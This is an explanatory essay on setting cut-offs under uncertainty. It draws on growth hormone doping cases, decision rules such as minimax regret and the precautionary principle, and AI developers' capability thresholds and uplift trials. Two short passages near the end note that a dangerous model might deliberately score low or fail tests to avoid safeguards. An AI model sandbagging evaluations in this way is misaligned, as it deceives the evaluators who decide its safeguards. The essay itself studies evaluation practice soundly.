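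The argument from distance is sound when a result would be positive under every plausible cut-off. About 1 clean man in 150,000 would have a ratio over 2.34, Sinkewitz's lowest reading, on the invented lognormal curve above, and about 1 in 24 million would on the gamma curve. Both estimates are far below 1 in 10,000, so an arbitrator wouldn't need to know which curve was right.

The panel called Sinkewitz's ratios "far higher" than the limits and described Veerpalu's 2.00 as close, but did not say how far above the limit a ratio had to be. In effect, it replaced a disputed published cut-off with a higher, unstated one. It also mistakenly swapped the limits for the two kits when making the comparison. Both of Sinkewitz's A-sample readings were lower than Veerpalu's. Sinkewitz's case was clearer only because all four readings must exceed the limits, and his lowest kit 2 reading was higher than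 Veerpalu's.

Even a result far above the limit can't rule out a cause that nobody has studied. If a rare harmless condition doubled the natural ratio, a clean athlete could test far above any limit based on ordinary athletes. The panel relied on experts who knew of no such condition.

### Lallukka and the re-estimated limits

In response to the Veerpalu decision, WADA asked two independent teams of statisticians, at McGill University in Montreal and Descartes University in Paris, to recalculate the limits. Their joint peer-reviewed paper, *hGH isoform differential immunoassays applied to blood samples from athletes* (Hanley, Saarela and colleagues, 2014), used 21,943 samples that laboratories had tested between 2009 and 2013. These included 10,155 samples from men for kit 1 and 5,092 for kit 2, compared with the 45 and 48 used to set the original limits.

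The limit for men stayed at 1.81 for kit 1 and rose 11%, to 1.87, for kit 2. If 1.87 is correct, the old kit 2 limit was about 10% too low. An error of that size would flag 3.5 times as many clean men as intended on that kit under the invented lognormal curve, and 5.4 times as many under the invented gamma curve. An athlete also had to exceed the kit 1 limit, so the effect on false accusations would have been smaller.

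The panel in the Veerpalu case had therefore been right to doubt the kit 2 limit. But Veerpalu's lowest reading, 2.00, was still 7% above the new limit of 1.87, so all four of his results would have been positive. He had argued that the laboratory had rounded that reading up from 1.96, but 1.96 is also above the new limit.

Lallukka's case tested whether the new calculation was good enough. He tested positive in September 2011, and a Finnish disciplinary board acquitted him in June 2013 because of the Veerpalu decision. Finland's anti-doping agency appealed, using an early report by the McGill team. The appeal board acquitted him again in December, partly because the new work was still unpublished and nobody had examined it scientifically.

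WADA then appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, and the statisticians' paper passed peer review while the case was under way. In *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014), the panel found that the paper answered all three earlier objections because it used far more samples, described its methods in detail and specified which results it had left out. Lallukka objected that WADA was applying new limits to an old test. The panel replied that the limits were evidence, not rules, and that he exceeded both the old and new ones. In November 2014, it banned him for two years, minus the 602 days he had already been suspended.

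A second test, in August 2012, also influenced the panel. Lallukka's kit 1 ratio had fallen from 3.74 to 1.86, and he did not explain the drop. The lower ratio was still slightly above the kit 1 limit, which could suggest a naturally high level or further doping. But even if 1.86 was his natural level, the earlier reading was about twice that.

Hanley and colleagues had largely avoided the circular exclusions. They kept suspicious results that exceeded the limit on only one kit, and positive results from three men who had appealed, however extreme. They removed nine athletes who had admitted doping or accepted their punishment without challenging the result. This is much better than removing values simply for being high, but an athlete with a naturally high ratio might accept a ban because an appeal costs too much. Removing that athlete would make the limit too low.

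Even with 10,155 samples, the statisticians had to fit a curve, because only about one clean man in a sample that size should exceed the 1-in-10,000 point. For kit 2, the expected number is about 0.5. Confirming the rate directly would take 30,000 or so clean cases, about three times the kit 1 sample. The new data can test the curve fairly well at the 1-in-1,000 point, where about ten men should exceed it, but the last part of the tail is still an extrapolation.

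The panel also didn't hear an opposing statistician. Lallukka said he couldn't afford to support his objections with evidence, and he didn't comment on the published paper when the Court invited him to. Independent re-estimation and better documentation settled the legal dispute about specificity, but another expert might still have found weaknesses. Laboratories still use the test, with separate limits for each kit and sex, according to *Detection of the GH Analogue Redalsomatropin Alfa in Sports Drug Testing*.

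### What the cases left unmeasured

FIS had also cited laboratory results as evidence for the original limits: more than 10,000 isoform tests had produced 12 positives. Four of the 12 athletes admitted using growth hormone, one had medical permission to use it, and three accepted the result without protest. The other four cases were still open.

This gives a rough check on specificity that doesn't depend on a curve. If the admissions were true and the seven athletes who neither admitted use nor had permission were all clean, the test wrongly flagged about 7 athletes in 10,000. That is above the target of 1 in 10,000 but still low. Veerpalu's side objected that some athletes might have confessed falsely to get a shorter ban, in which case the rate could have been higher.

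The same results provide almost no information about the test's sensitivity. Twelve positives could mean that few athletes were using growth hormone, or that many were and the test missed nearly all of them. Fischer and Berry point out that nobody had measured how the ratio is distributed among users. In their 2009 paper, the developers followed 20 recreational athletes after an injection, but they reported percentage changes from the athletes' starting levels and not the ratios themselves, so readers couldn't calculate how many would have exceeded 1.81 or 1.68.

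FIS argued that giving growth hormone to elite athletes to test the decision limits would be unethical. That argument doesn't rule out a trial in trained volunteers, like the placebo-controlled EPO study of cyclists, though the trial's sensitivity figure would have the same limitations as that study's.

Timing is probably the test's main weakness. *Growth hormone*, a review of the hormone's isoforms and how laboratories measure them, puts the detection window at the first 12 to 36 hours after a dose. If an athlete injects once a week, a blood test at a random time has only a 7% to 21% chance of falling within that window, even if the ratio stays above the limits for the whole window. Raising the kit 2 limit to 1.87 would have let more users escape detection, but WADA couldn't estimate how many without a curve for users.

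## Choosing a cut-off when error rates are known only as ranges

WADA could not have learned how many growth hormone users each limit would miss by collecting more samples from clean athletes. AI developers face a similar problem because they have no confirmed dangerous models to test. The cost rule requires both error rates, so if the evidence gives only a range for one of them, whoever sets the cut-off needs another rule for handling that range.

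### Why more data may not narrow the range

The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, separates two sources of doubt. Statistical imprecision comes from a small sample and disappears as the sample grows. An identification problem remains even with unlimited data, because the data are of the wrong kind. Often such data still narrow the possible values to a range, which economists call partial identification. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) uses "ambiguity" for decisions that have to rest on such a range.

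Suppose a laboratory collects 100 samples from confirmed dopers but loses 20 in a freezer failure, and the test flags 60 of the remaining 80. The test's sensitivity is 60% if it would have missed all 20 lost samples and 80% if it would have caught them all. The range would be just as wide with 10,000 samples if the same share were lost. The laboratory could assume that the lost samples resemble the rest and report 75%, but it may have no evidence for that assumption. When a model refuses questions on a knowledge test, those answers are also missing data, and its accuracy on them might differ from its accuracy on the questions it answered.

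Mislabelled reference cases also produce ranges of possible error rates. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calculates bounds on a medical test's performance when the reference test used to check it also makes mistakes. When the reference test was assumed to be less sensitive, the lower bound on the medical test's sensitivity fell, but the upper bound did not rise.

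Combining several ranges can produce a narrower one. Manski gives an example where data on three doctors' patients put the chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If the true chance is the same for all three groups, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6, since only those values fit every range. Three laboratories could combine their estimates of a test's sensitivity in this way, but only if they test similar people by the same method. Manski warns more generally that stronger assumptions give narrower but less believable conclusions.

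### Four rules for a disputed test

In the earlier example with two bell curves, the average dangerous model scored 2 points higher than the average safe one. Suppose experts now disagree about whether this gap is 2 or only 1. One model in ten is still dangerous, and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive. The cost rule gives

cut-off = gap / 2 + (1 / gap) × ln[(C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π]

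which is −0.20 for a gap of 2 and −1.91 for a gap of 1. With the smaller gap, more dangerous models have low scores, so the developer has to flag almost everything to catch them.

There are at least four ways to choose a single cut-off:

- The **Bayesian rule** gives each possible gap a probability and minimises the average cost.
- The **worst-case rule** assumes the gap that would make each cut-off most costly, then picks the cut-off for which that cost is lowest. Economists, who usually count benefits instead of costs, call it maximin.
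- The **minimax regret rule** compares each cut-off with the best one for each gap. The difference in cost is the regret, and the rule minimises the largest regret.
- The **margin method** applies the cost rule to one estimate of the gap, then moves the cut-off by some amount for safety.

The table gives the expected loss for 1,000 models, counting a false positive as one unit. The Bayesian row is based on equal probabilities for the two gaps, and the margin of 0.5 is arbitrary.

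| Method | Cut-off | Cost if the gap is 1 | Cost if the gap is 2 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a gap of 2 | −0.20 | 1,666 | 660 | 773 |
| Assume a gap of 2, with a margin | −0.70 | 1,128 | 717 | 235 |
| Minimax regret | −0.96 | 997 | 764 | 104 |
| Bayesian | −1.28 | 923 | 814 | 154 |
| Worst case | −1.91 | 893 | 875 | 215 |
| Flag every model | None | 900 | 900 | 240 |

Ignoring the dispute is the most damaging mistake here. A developer that uses a cut-off of −0.20 when the gap is really 1 has a loss of 1,666 units. It could have kept the loss to 893, so its regret is 773. The opposite mistake, using a cut-off of −1.91 when the gap is 2, leads to a regret of only 215.

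The Bayesian rule has the lowest average cost, 869 units, but to use it the developer must assign probabilities to the two gaps. If the developer is 90% sure that the gap is 2, the cut-off rises from −1.28 to −0.44, so a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to assign that gap a high probability.

Averaging the gaps instead of the costs gives a worse cut-off. For a gap of 1.5, the cost rule puts the cut-off at −0.86, with an average cost of about 893. In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) study this practice of treating an estimate as accurate, which they call plug-in prediction. They show that a threshold that is best when the model is correct may be poor when the model is wrong.

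The worst-case rule needs no probabilities, but it depends only on the most pessimistic expert's estimate. If a third expert thinks the gap could be 0, which would make the test worthless, the rule flags every model, whatever its score. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove a similar result in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. In the problems they study, a policy maker who uses a worst-case rule to decide on a new policy keeps the status quo regardless of the data.

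Minimax regret is less extreme. With gaps from 0 to 2, the rule puts the cut-off at about −1.98, so a model with a very low score can still avoid the safeguards. But adding an option that nobody would choose can change the regrets of the other options, and so change which of them the rule recommends. The result also depends only on the two most extreme estimates, even if nearly all the experts agree on something in between.

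*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes industrial guard bands as implicit approximations to the cost rule. In the example, a margin of 0.5 approximates the rule poorly, giving more than twice the regret of the best cut-off, while a margin of 0.76 would match the best cut-off. The margin method is simple to explain and audit, but someone has to work out what the margin implies about costs.

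Manski (2013) argues in *Diagnostic testing and treatment under ambiguity* that a doctor with partial knowledge usually cannot find the best treatment. The choice must then depend on the doctor's aims and decision rule as well as the evidence. Two developers with the same test results could therefore set different cut-offs without either making a mistake. They should at least say which rule they used.

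### One model with a disputed probability

Sometimes the dispute is about a single model that has already been tested. If experts put its probability of danger between a low value L and a high value H, minimax regret takes a simple form. The largest regret from applying safeguards is C_FP − L × (C_FP + C_FN), and the largest regret from not applying them is H × (C_FP + C_FN) − C_FP. The second is greater when

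(L + H) / 2 > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is the cost rule applied to the midpoint of the range.

If a miss is four times as bad as a false positive, safeguards are justified when the probability that the model has the dangerous capability is above 20%. If that probability is known only to be between 5% and 30%, the midpoint is 17.5%, which is below the threshold, so the minimax-regret choice is not to apply safeguards. The worst-case choice is to apply them, because the expected loss could be as high as 1.2 without safeguards but only 0.95 with them, counting a false positive as 1. If the whole range were on one side of 20%, every rule would give the same answer, however wide the range was.

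Manski points out that a health planner who doesn't know which of two treatments is better can reduce the largest regret by giving some patients one treatment and the rest the other. In the example above, applying safeguards to 40% of cases would reduce the largest regret from 0.5 to 0.3. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that when the range is wide enough, there are infinitely many minimax regret rules, and all of them sometimes randomise.

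This is poor advice for most AI safeguards. Giving one group of patients the worse treatment doesn't affect the other group, but if 60% of a model's users have unfiltered access, an attacker only has to be one of them or borrow one of their accounts.

### Doubt can raise a cut-off

In the example, the dispute lowers the cut-off under every rule. If the weights on the two errors are reversed, so that a false positive is 100 times as bad as a miss, the dispute raises the cut-off under every rule.

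| Rule | Cut-off if a miss is 100 times worse | Cut-off if a false positive is 100 times worse |
|---|---|---|
| Gap known to be 2 | −0.20 | 4.40 |
| Minimax regret, gap of 1 or 2 | −0.96 | 4.70 |
| Bayesian, gaps equally likely | −1.28 | 4.73 |
| Worst case, gap of 1 or 2 | −1.91 | 7.30 |

The less informative a test is, the less reason it gives its user to depart from what they would have done without it. For a biological evaluation, where misses are much worse than false positives, that default is to add safeguards, so doubt about the test is a reason to lower the cut-off. The same doubt is a reason to raise the cut-off of a doping test, because false positives are much worse there and the default is to leave people alone. At a cut-off of 7.30, the doping test would practically never flag anyone.

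The best cut-off depends on the base rate as well as the costs. If a miss and a false positive are equally bad, it is 2.10 for a gap of 2 and 2.70 for a gap of 1. It rises as the gap shrinks because safe models outnumber dangerous ones by nine to one.

The cut-off also depends on what the doubt is about. Sevim and Felder (2022), in *Decision Thresholds for Medical Tests Under Ambiguity Aversion*, use a model in which doctors dislike not knowing the right probability. Doctors who are unsure how likely the disease is start treating on weaker evidence, because treatment narrows the difference between the patient's good and bad prospects. But they need stronger evidence if they are unsure whether the treatment will work, because a failed treatment could leave the patient worse off.

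AI safeguards can fail like this too. For example, a cyber filter might block defenders while skilled attackers get around it. Doubt about the model's capabilities is a reason to use the filter more readily, but doubt about the filter itself counts against doing so.

### When the result shouldn't affect the decision

If the gap is 1, the cut-off of −1.91 clears only about 25 of every 900 safe models and misses a dangerous model about once in every 5,500 models tested. The total cost is 893 units per 1,000 models, compared with 900 for putting safeguards on every model without testing. If the test costs more than 7 units per 1,000 models, the developer should skip it and apply the safeguards. If the gap is 0.5, the cut-off is −4.57, and the test would almost never clear a model.

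For a test that gives only a positive or a negative result, the condition is easy to check. A negative result justifies leaving out the safeguards only if

(1 − sensitivity) / specificity < (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

The right-hand side is 0.09 in this example. For the invented test from the first section, with 40% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the left-hand side is 0.61, so a negative result shouldn't change the decision. For it to do so at the same specificity, the sensitivity would have to be above 91%. Disagreement among experts about the sensitivity therefore affects the decision only if their estimates fall on both sides of 91%, as 85% and 95% do. If they disagree about whether it is 40% or 80%, the developer should apply the safeguards either way.

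A test that can't justify releasing a model without safeguards may still be useful for other decisions, such as choosing which models a developer should study more closely. If a false positive would do more harm than a false negative, the same calculation would measure how convincing a positive result is.

### The grey zone

A single cut-off forces a yes-or-no decision on the cases where the evidence is weakest. Doctors often use two cut-offs instead and call the scores between them a grey zone. *Antibodies in the Diagnosis of Coeliac Disease* argues that a diagnostic procedure needs a grey zone for both its positive and negative results to be more than 90% reliable across a broad range of prevalence. For one antibody, the researchers counted a child as clear of the disease below the manufacturer's cut-off of 20 units per millilitre and as having it only at ten times the upper limit of normal,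 and they treated results in between as unclear.

*Clinical utility and psychometric validity of the International Adjustment Disorder Questionnaire* sets two cut-offs by their error rates. The lower one has 95% sensitivity and leads to closer monitoring, while the upper one has 95% specificity and leads to action. In the example with two bell curves, the upper cut-off would be 1.64 whichever expert is right, because it depends only on the scores of safe models. The lower one would be 0.36 if the gap between the curves is 2 and −0.64 if it is 1. This method doesn't account for how bad each kind of error is. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false positive, a developer that took no action below 0.36 would be far too lenient.

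The grey zone can instead cover the scores where the experts' cut-offs lead to different decisions. Under both cut-offs, a model scoring above −0.20 needs safeguards and one scoring below −1.91 doesn't, so the zone runs from −1.91 to −0.20. It contains 39% of safe models, and 1% of dangerous models if the gap is 2 or 11% if it is 1. In the growth hormone cases, a kit 2 ratio between the original and re-estimated limits would have fallen in a similar zone.

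For a score in the zone, the developer applies a provisional response, preferably one that is easy to apply and reverse, and does more testing. The second test needs to have different sources of error from the first. If a model scored low because the evaluators gave it poor tools, testing it again with the same tools will probably give another low score. The developer also needs to decide in advance how long the provisional response will last and what to do if the new evidence is also inconclusive. Otherwise a temporary filter could become permanent without justification, or lapse only because a deadline passed.

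### Whether to wait for more validation

More validation is worth doing only if it could change the decision. The value of information is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding with the new evidence.

Suppose a study could reveal whether the gap is 1 or 2, and the developer thinks the two equally likely. Without the study, the best cut-off has an average cost of 869 units per 1,000 models. With it, the developer would set the cut-off at −1.91 if the gap is 1 or −0.20 if it is 2, and the average cost would fall to 777 units. The study is therefore worth 92 units per 1,000 models. One unit is the cost of unnecessary safeguards on one model over its lifetime, so for a single release, even perfect knowledge of the gap is worth about 9% of that cost.

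*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) measures the value of learning by how much it reduces the largest regret, which requires no probabilities. Here, learning the gap would reduce that regret from 104 units per 1,000 models to zero.

Waiting also causes losses, which depend on what the developer does in the meantime. Assume the model will be in use for 12 months, its benefits and harms are spread evenly over that time, and the study takes one month. Holding the model back for that month means losing 0.25 units of benefit.

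| Choice | Cost in the first month | Cost in the other 11 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide now | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Release with safeguards during the study | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Hold the model back during the study | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.96 |

Releasing the model with provisional safeguards while the study runs is the best choice, provided that the study adds a loss of less than about 0.08 units. Holding the model back causes a loss greater than the value of the information. Releasing it without safeguards during the study would be the worst choice, with a total loss of about 1.5 units. If the loss from holding the model back were only 0.1 units, holding it back would be better than deciding now, so the answer depends heavily on that figure.

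A year-long study would come too late to help this model. It could still be worthwhile if the developer expected to use the same test on later models, since the benefit for ten models would be about 0.9 units. The laboratory trial of novices had this kind of value. But the 0.9-unit estimate assumes that the test works equally well on later models, which becomes less likely as they change.

Manski observes that planners who mistakenly believe their predictions are accurate won't recognise the potential value of new research. For example, a developer that is certain the gap is 2 would calculate that the study is worth nothing.

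### The precautionary principle

People often defend early safeguards by appealing to the precautionary principle. A well-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. For an AI model with inconclusive test results, the argument could go like this:

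1. The model may have a capability that could contribute to catastrophic and irreversible harm.
2. This is a realistic possibility, with some evidence behind it.
3. Nobody can give it a reliable probability.
4. Safeguards would prevent much of the harm.
5. The worst effects of the safeguards are far less serious, and the developer and its users give up relatively little by accepting them.
6. When all of this is true, people should take the precaution without waiting for proof.
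7. Therefore, the developer should apply the safeguards now.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks too. A principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm can forbid both regulating something and leaving it alone, so it gives no guidance. Withholding a cyber model might prevent an attack, but it might also stop defenders from finding a weakness before attackers do. According to Sunstein, the principle seems clear only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

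The objection defeats a version of the argument that leaves out premise 5. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), defends a narrower version that keeps it. He borrows three conditions from John Rawls for when it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome: the probabilities are unknown or unreliable, the decision maker cares relatively little about the gains given up, and the alternatives have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. If a precaution could itself lead to catastrophe, these conditions don't justify it.

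Daniel Steel, who also worked with Kaivanto on the costs implied by error rates, replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that precautions should be proportionate. A precaution must be consistent, meaning that the same version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also rule it out because of its side effects. It should also be efficient, meaning that people should prefer less costly precautions among the consistent ones. If monitoring costs less than restricting access and would prevent as much harm, Steel's principle favours monitoring.

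With these replies, the principle avoids contradiction, but the argument still depends heavily on premises 4 and 5. Both are plausible for a filter that blocks a few dangerous biology questions. For withholding a model that hospitals or network defenders would rely on, premise 5 needs separate evidence. In the worked example, if the gap is 2, the worst-case cut-off produces a loss 215 units higher than necessary, an increase of a third, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is "relatively little". The argument doesn't support low cut-offs in doping cases, because a missed doper is not a catastrophe.

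### Invented costs and false precision

All these methods except the precautionary principle need a figure for how much worse one error is than the other. Critics can fairly object that nobody knows whether missing a dangerous model is 30, 100 or 3,000 times as bad as a false positive. If we put a guess into a formula and get −0.20, the result looks like a measurement. Manski calls such unsupported exactness "incredible certitude."

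*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* bases its misuse thresholds on expected harm and is open to this objection. The paper partly meets it by listing which inputs are supported by outside evidence and which are provisional until experts supply estimates. It acknowledges that important numerical uncertainties remain for cyber risk, and that it lacks a key input for biological risk, experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack.

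The developer can use sensitivity analysis, varying the doubtful figures and checking whether the decision changes. This is better than leaving the figures out, which would only hide the judgement about how bad each kind of error would be.

| How many times worse a miss is | Cut-off if the gap is 2 | Cut-off if the gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 100 | −0.20 | −1.91 |
| 1,000 | −1.36 | −4.21 |

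A model that scores 1.2 is positive in every cell of this table, so the developer can apply safeguards without settling either dispute. A model that scores 0 is negative in the first row and positive in the others, so the dispute about costs matters more for that model than the dispute about the gap.

The developer can also calculate how many times as bad as a false alarm a miss must be to justify safeguards. For a score of 0, this ratio is about 15 if the gap is 1 and 67 if it is 2. Someone who thinks a miss is at least 67 times as bad should therefore favour safeguards whichever expert is right, and someone who thinks it is less than 15 times as bad should oppose them. If one model in 20 is dangerous, instead of one in ten, the two figures rise to about 31 and 140. People who cannot agree on an exact ratio may still agree that it is above 140.

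If the decision changes within the plausible range, sensitivity analysis can't show which answer is right, and the developer still needs one of the four rules. The analysis also covers only the possibilities someone thought to include. Manski notes that decision theory starts from a list of possible states of the world and doesn't deal with states missing from the list. Both experts in the example assume bell curves and a model that tries its best. If a dangerous model deliberately scored −3, every cut-off in the table except −4.21 would clear it.

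## How AI developers turn a capability threshold into a test score

The methods in the previous section are for choosing a cut-off on a score that already exists. AI developers start with a description of something a model might help people do, such as make a biological weapon, and have to work out which test and what score correspond to it. If they get this wrong, the cut-off can be in the wrong place even if they have weighed false positives and misses correctly.

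### From a threat to a number

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two models released in May 2025, allows a reader to follow the steps for biological weapons:

1. The threat model describes who might cause harm and how. Here, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, attempt a long process whose steps often fail.
2. The capability threshold is that the model could "significantly help" these people make or obtain a weapon and use it.
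3. The proxy tasks included writing a plan, answering virology questions and doing the parts of the work that need only a computer.
4. The baseline is what people could achieve without the model. Anthropic used the tools available in 2023.
5. The cut-off in one trial was a fivefold improvement over the baseline, which Anthropic thought would create significant additional risk.
6. The margin allows for error. In the same trial, Anthropic considered the risk acceptable only if the improvement was 2.8-fold or less.

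The developer first has to choose which threats to test for. OpenAI sets thresholds only for dangers that it considers plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring a danger to be measurable is practical, but it can exclude a serious danger that nobody can test for well. OpenAI has no threshold for help with nuclear weapons, for example, partly because researchers can't fully study the subject without classified information.

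### The thresholds developers use

The table compares the biological and research thresholds in the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 with those in OpenAI's April 2025 framework. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since the Hugging Face breach, so the framework's wording may change.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, lower threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic training to make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | The model gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat |
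| Biology, upper threshold | The model can replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would need to develop and deploy a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the engineering of a threat without human help |
| AI research, lower threshold | | The model is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant |
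| AI research, upper threshold | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation | The model fully automates AI research, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 |

Although OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower biological thresholds look similar, a model could cross OpenAI's and stay below Anthropic's if it helped novices make a pathogen but not release it. OpenAI also measures help against the tools available in 2021, before the public had capable chatbots, so it may count help that Anthropic, which uses a 2023 baseline, does not.

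The thresholds for faster research contain numbers, but a developer can observe a speed-up only after it has begun. OpenAI calls its threshold a "lagging indicator". Anthropic's threshold covers expected speed-ups as well as observed ones.

OpenAI's cyber thresholds follow the same pattern. A model is rated High if it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or automate finding and using important vulnerabilities. It is rated Critical, as Astra was, if it can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many hardened systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

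Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that the levels cover cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and AI research, usually with a single level for each danger. They criticise the company for linking the levels to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened" or "severe".

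### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

All these thresholds mainly describe what a model can do, whereas a risk threshold would limit the expected harm from releasing it. Suppose five groups a year try to cause a biological attack, each has a 1% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 500 deaths a year. If a model raises each group's chance to 2.5%, it adds 750 expected deaths a year.

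The calculation depends on figures that nobody knows well, such as the number of attempts a year. If there is one attempt every 20 years instead of five a year, the same model adds 7.5 expected deaths a year. A developer with a risk threshold of 100 expected deaths a year would add safeguards if there were five attempts a year but not if there were one every 20 years, even though the model and the trial results are identical. With a capability threshold of a twofold increase in success, it would add safeguards in both cases. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) studies capability thresholds partly because risk thresholds require data on actual harm, which are hard to get.

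Developers that use capability thresholds still need these figures. To choose a twofold or fivefold increase, a developer has to assume something about how many people will try and how much damage they would do, but these assumptions are harder for outsiders to see. Stelling and colleagues examined 12 developers' frameworks and found that none stated the highest probability the developer would accept for a harm of a given severity. xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but neither gives an acceptable probability.

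### Four ways to set the cut-off

A developer can compare the model with human experts. Anthropic counted the Virology Capabilities Test as positive if a model matched the experts' average of 22.1%. On another test, of 33 questions about biological weapons, Anthropic required the model to match or beat experts on at least 27. This method assumes that a novice with the model would perform about as well as the model alone. Zhang and colleagues found that novices often did worse than the models they were using, which suggests that the method can produce false positives. It can also produce false negatives, because a model may not need to match experts to help someone who knows very little.

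A short test adds random error too. A model that would match or beat experts on 85% of all such questions has about a 22% chance of doing so on fewer than 27 of the 33 on the test. Anthropic also considered the scores on this test unreliable because people had graded the answers.

An uplift ratio measures help to people more directly, but the same ratio can describe very different dangers. A rise in success from 1% to 5% and one from 20% to 100% are both fivefold. The ratio also depends on how old the baseline is. If each new model raises novices' success by 30% over the previous one, a developer that compares each model only with its predecessor will measure a ratio of 1.3 every time, even though success after five models is 3.7 times the original rate.

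Another method is to ask the model to complete a chain of tasks. If there are ten steps and the model has a 90% chance of completing each, it will complete them all only about 35% of the time. A developer who sets the threshold at completing every step assumes that one failed step would stop an attacker. A person who could fix the failed step, or find help with it elsewhere, might succeed with a model that fails the test.

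The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Anthropic scored one chain of virology tasks by whether the model succeeded in at least one of five attempts. A model with a 22% chance of success on each attempt has a 71% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. On this test, Anthropic could rule the capability out if the score was below 50%, counted a score above 80% as positive, and called for more evaluation in between. The same model would therefore be in the lowest zone with one attempt and the middle zone with five. Five attempts are the better choice if an attacker could recognise the successful one.

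The fourth method uses expert judgement instead of a numerical cut-off. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, a consulting firm, questioned the models over three days and judged whether releasing them without stronger safeguards would meaningfully increase the risk. Experts can notice a danger that the designers of a fixed test didn't think of. But the developer has to trust the experts without knowing how often they are wrong.

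### Why a rule-out test should be easy

A developer that wants to show a model is safe should use a test that is easier than the real task, because a low score on such a test is reassuring, although a high one is ambiguous. Ho and Berg made the same point about scores on biology benchmarks.

The table shows this for invented tests and a model with a 10% prior probability of being dangerous. Passing is the positive result.

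| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Probability of danger after failing | Probability of danger after passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, to rule danger out | 99% | 70% | 0.4% | 14% |
| Hard, to confirm danger | 30% | 1% | 7% | 77% |
| The easy test, after models improve | 99% | 95% | 2% | 10% |

Failing the easy test is strong evidence that a model is safe, but passing it is very weak evidence that the model is dangerous. The reverse is true of the hard test. A developer that uses an easy test to clear models therefore needs another test for the models that pass. The hard test is usually much more expensive because it tends to involve a trial with people.

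The last row describes a saturated test, one on which nearly every new model reaches the threshold score. The test still flags dangerous models, but it is of little use because it also flags most safe ones.

The argument also assumes that anyone who can do the real task can do the easier one. A model that refuses to answer or deliberately fails can score low on the easier task even if it could do the real one, which is one reason Anthropic tests versions without safety training where it can. Its policy of reporting the highest score from any version of the model also adds a small safety margin against misses. If five versions were equally capable and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest would be about 3.5 points above their true level on average.

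### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

The trial with the 5 and 2.8 cut-offs measured whether AI helped people write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days. One group used only basic internet resources, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans on their key steps.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to the internet group |
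|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

The ratio for Opus 4 was below 2.8, which, taken literally, meant the risk was acceptable. But Anthropic judged the result too close to 2.8 to rule the capability out, so it released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution. It kept the existing safeguards for Sonnet 4.

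Sampling error alone justifies treating the two models differently. The range around the Opus 4 ratio depends on what the ± figures mean.

| If the ± figure is | Approximate 95% range for the Opus 4 ratio, with nine people in each group |
|---|---|
| The standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| A 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| The standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 |

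All three ranges include 2.8. Suppose Anthropic had used a guard band, as WADA does for salbutamol, so that a model with a true ratio of exactly 2.8 had only a 5% chance of passing. On the first interpretation, the observed ratio would have had to be below about 2.1, so Sonnet 4 would have passed and Opus 4 would have failed. The second interpretation leads to the same decisions, although Sonnet 4 only just passes.

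No model could have reached the upper cut-off, a ratio of 5, because the internet group scored 25% and even a group with perfect plans could have scored only four times as much. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this meant a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also out of reach, since the largest possible gain was 75. The trial may therefore have had no way to confirm that a model was dangerous, although it could clear one.

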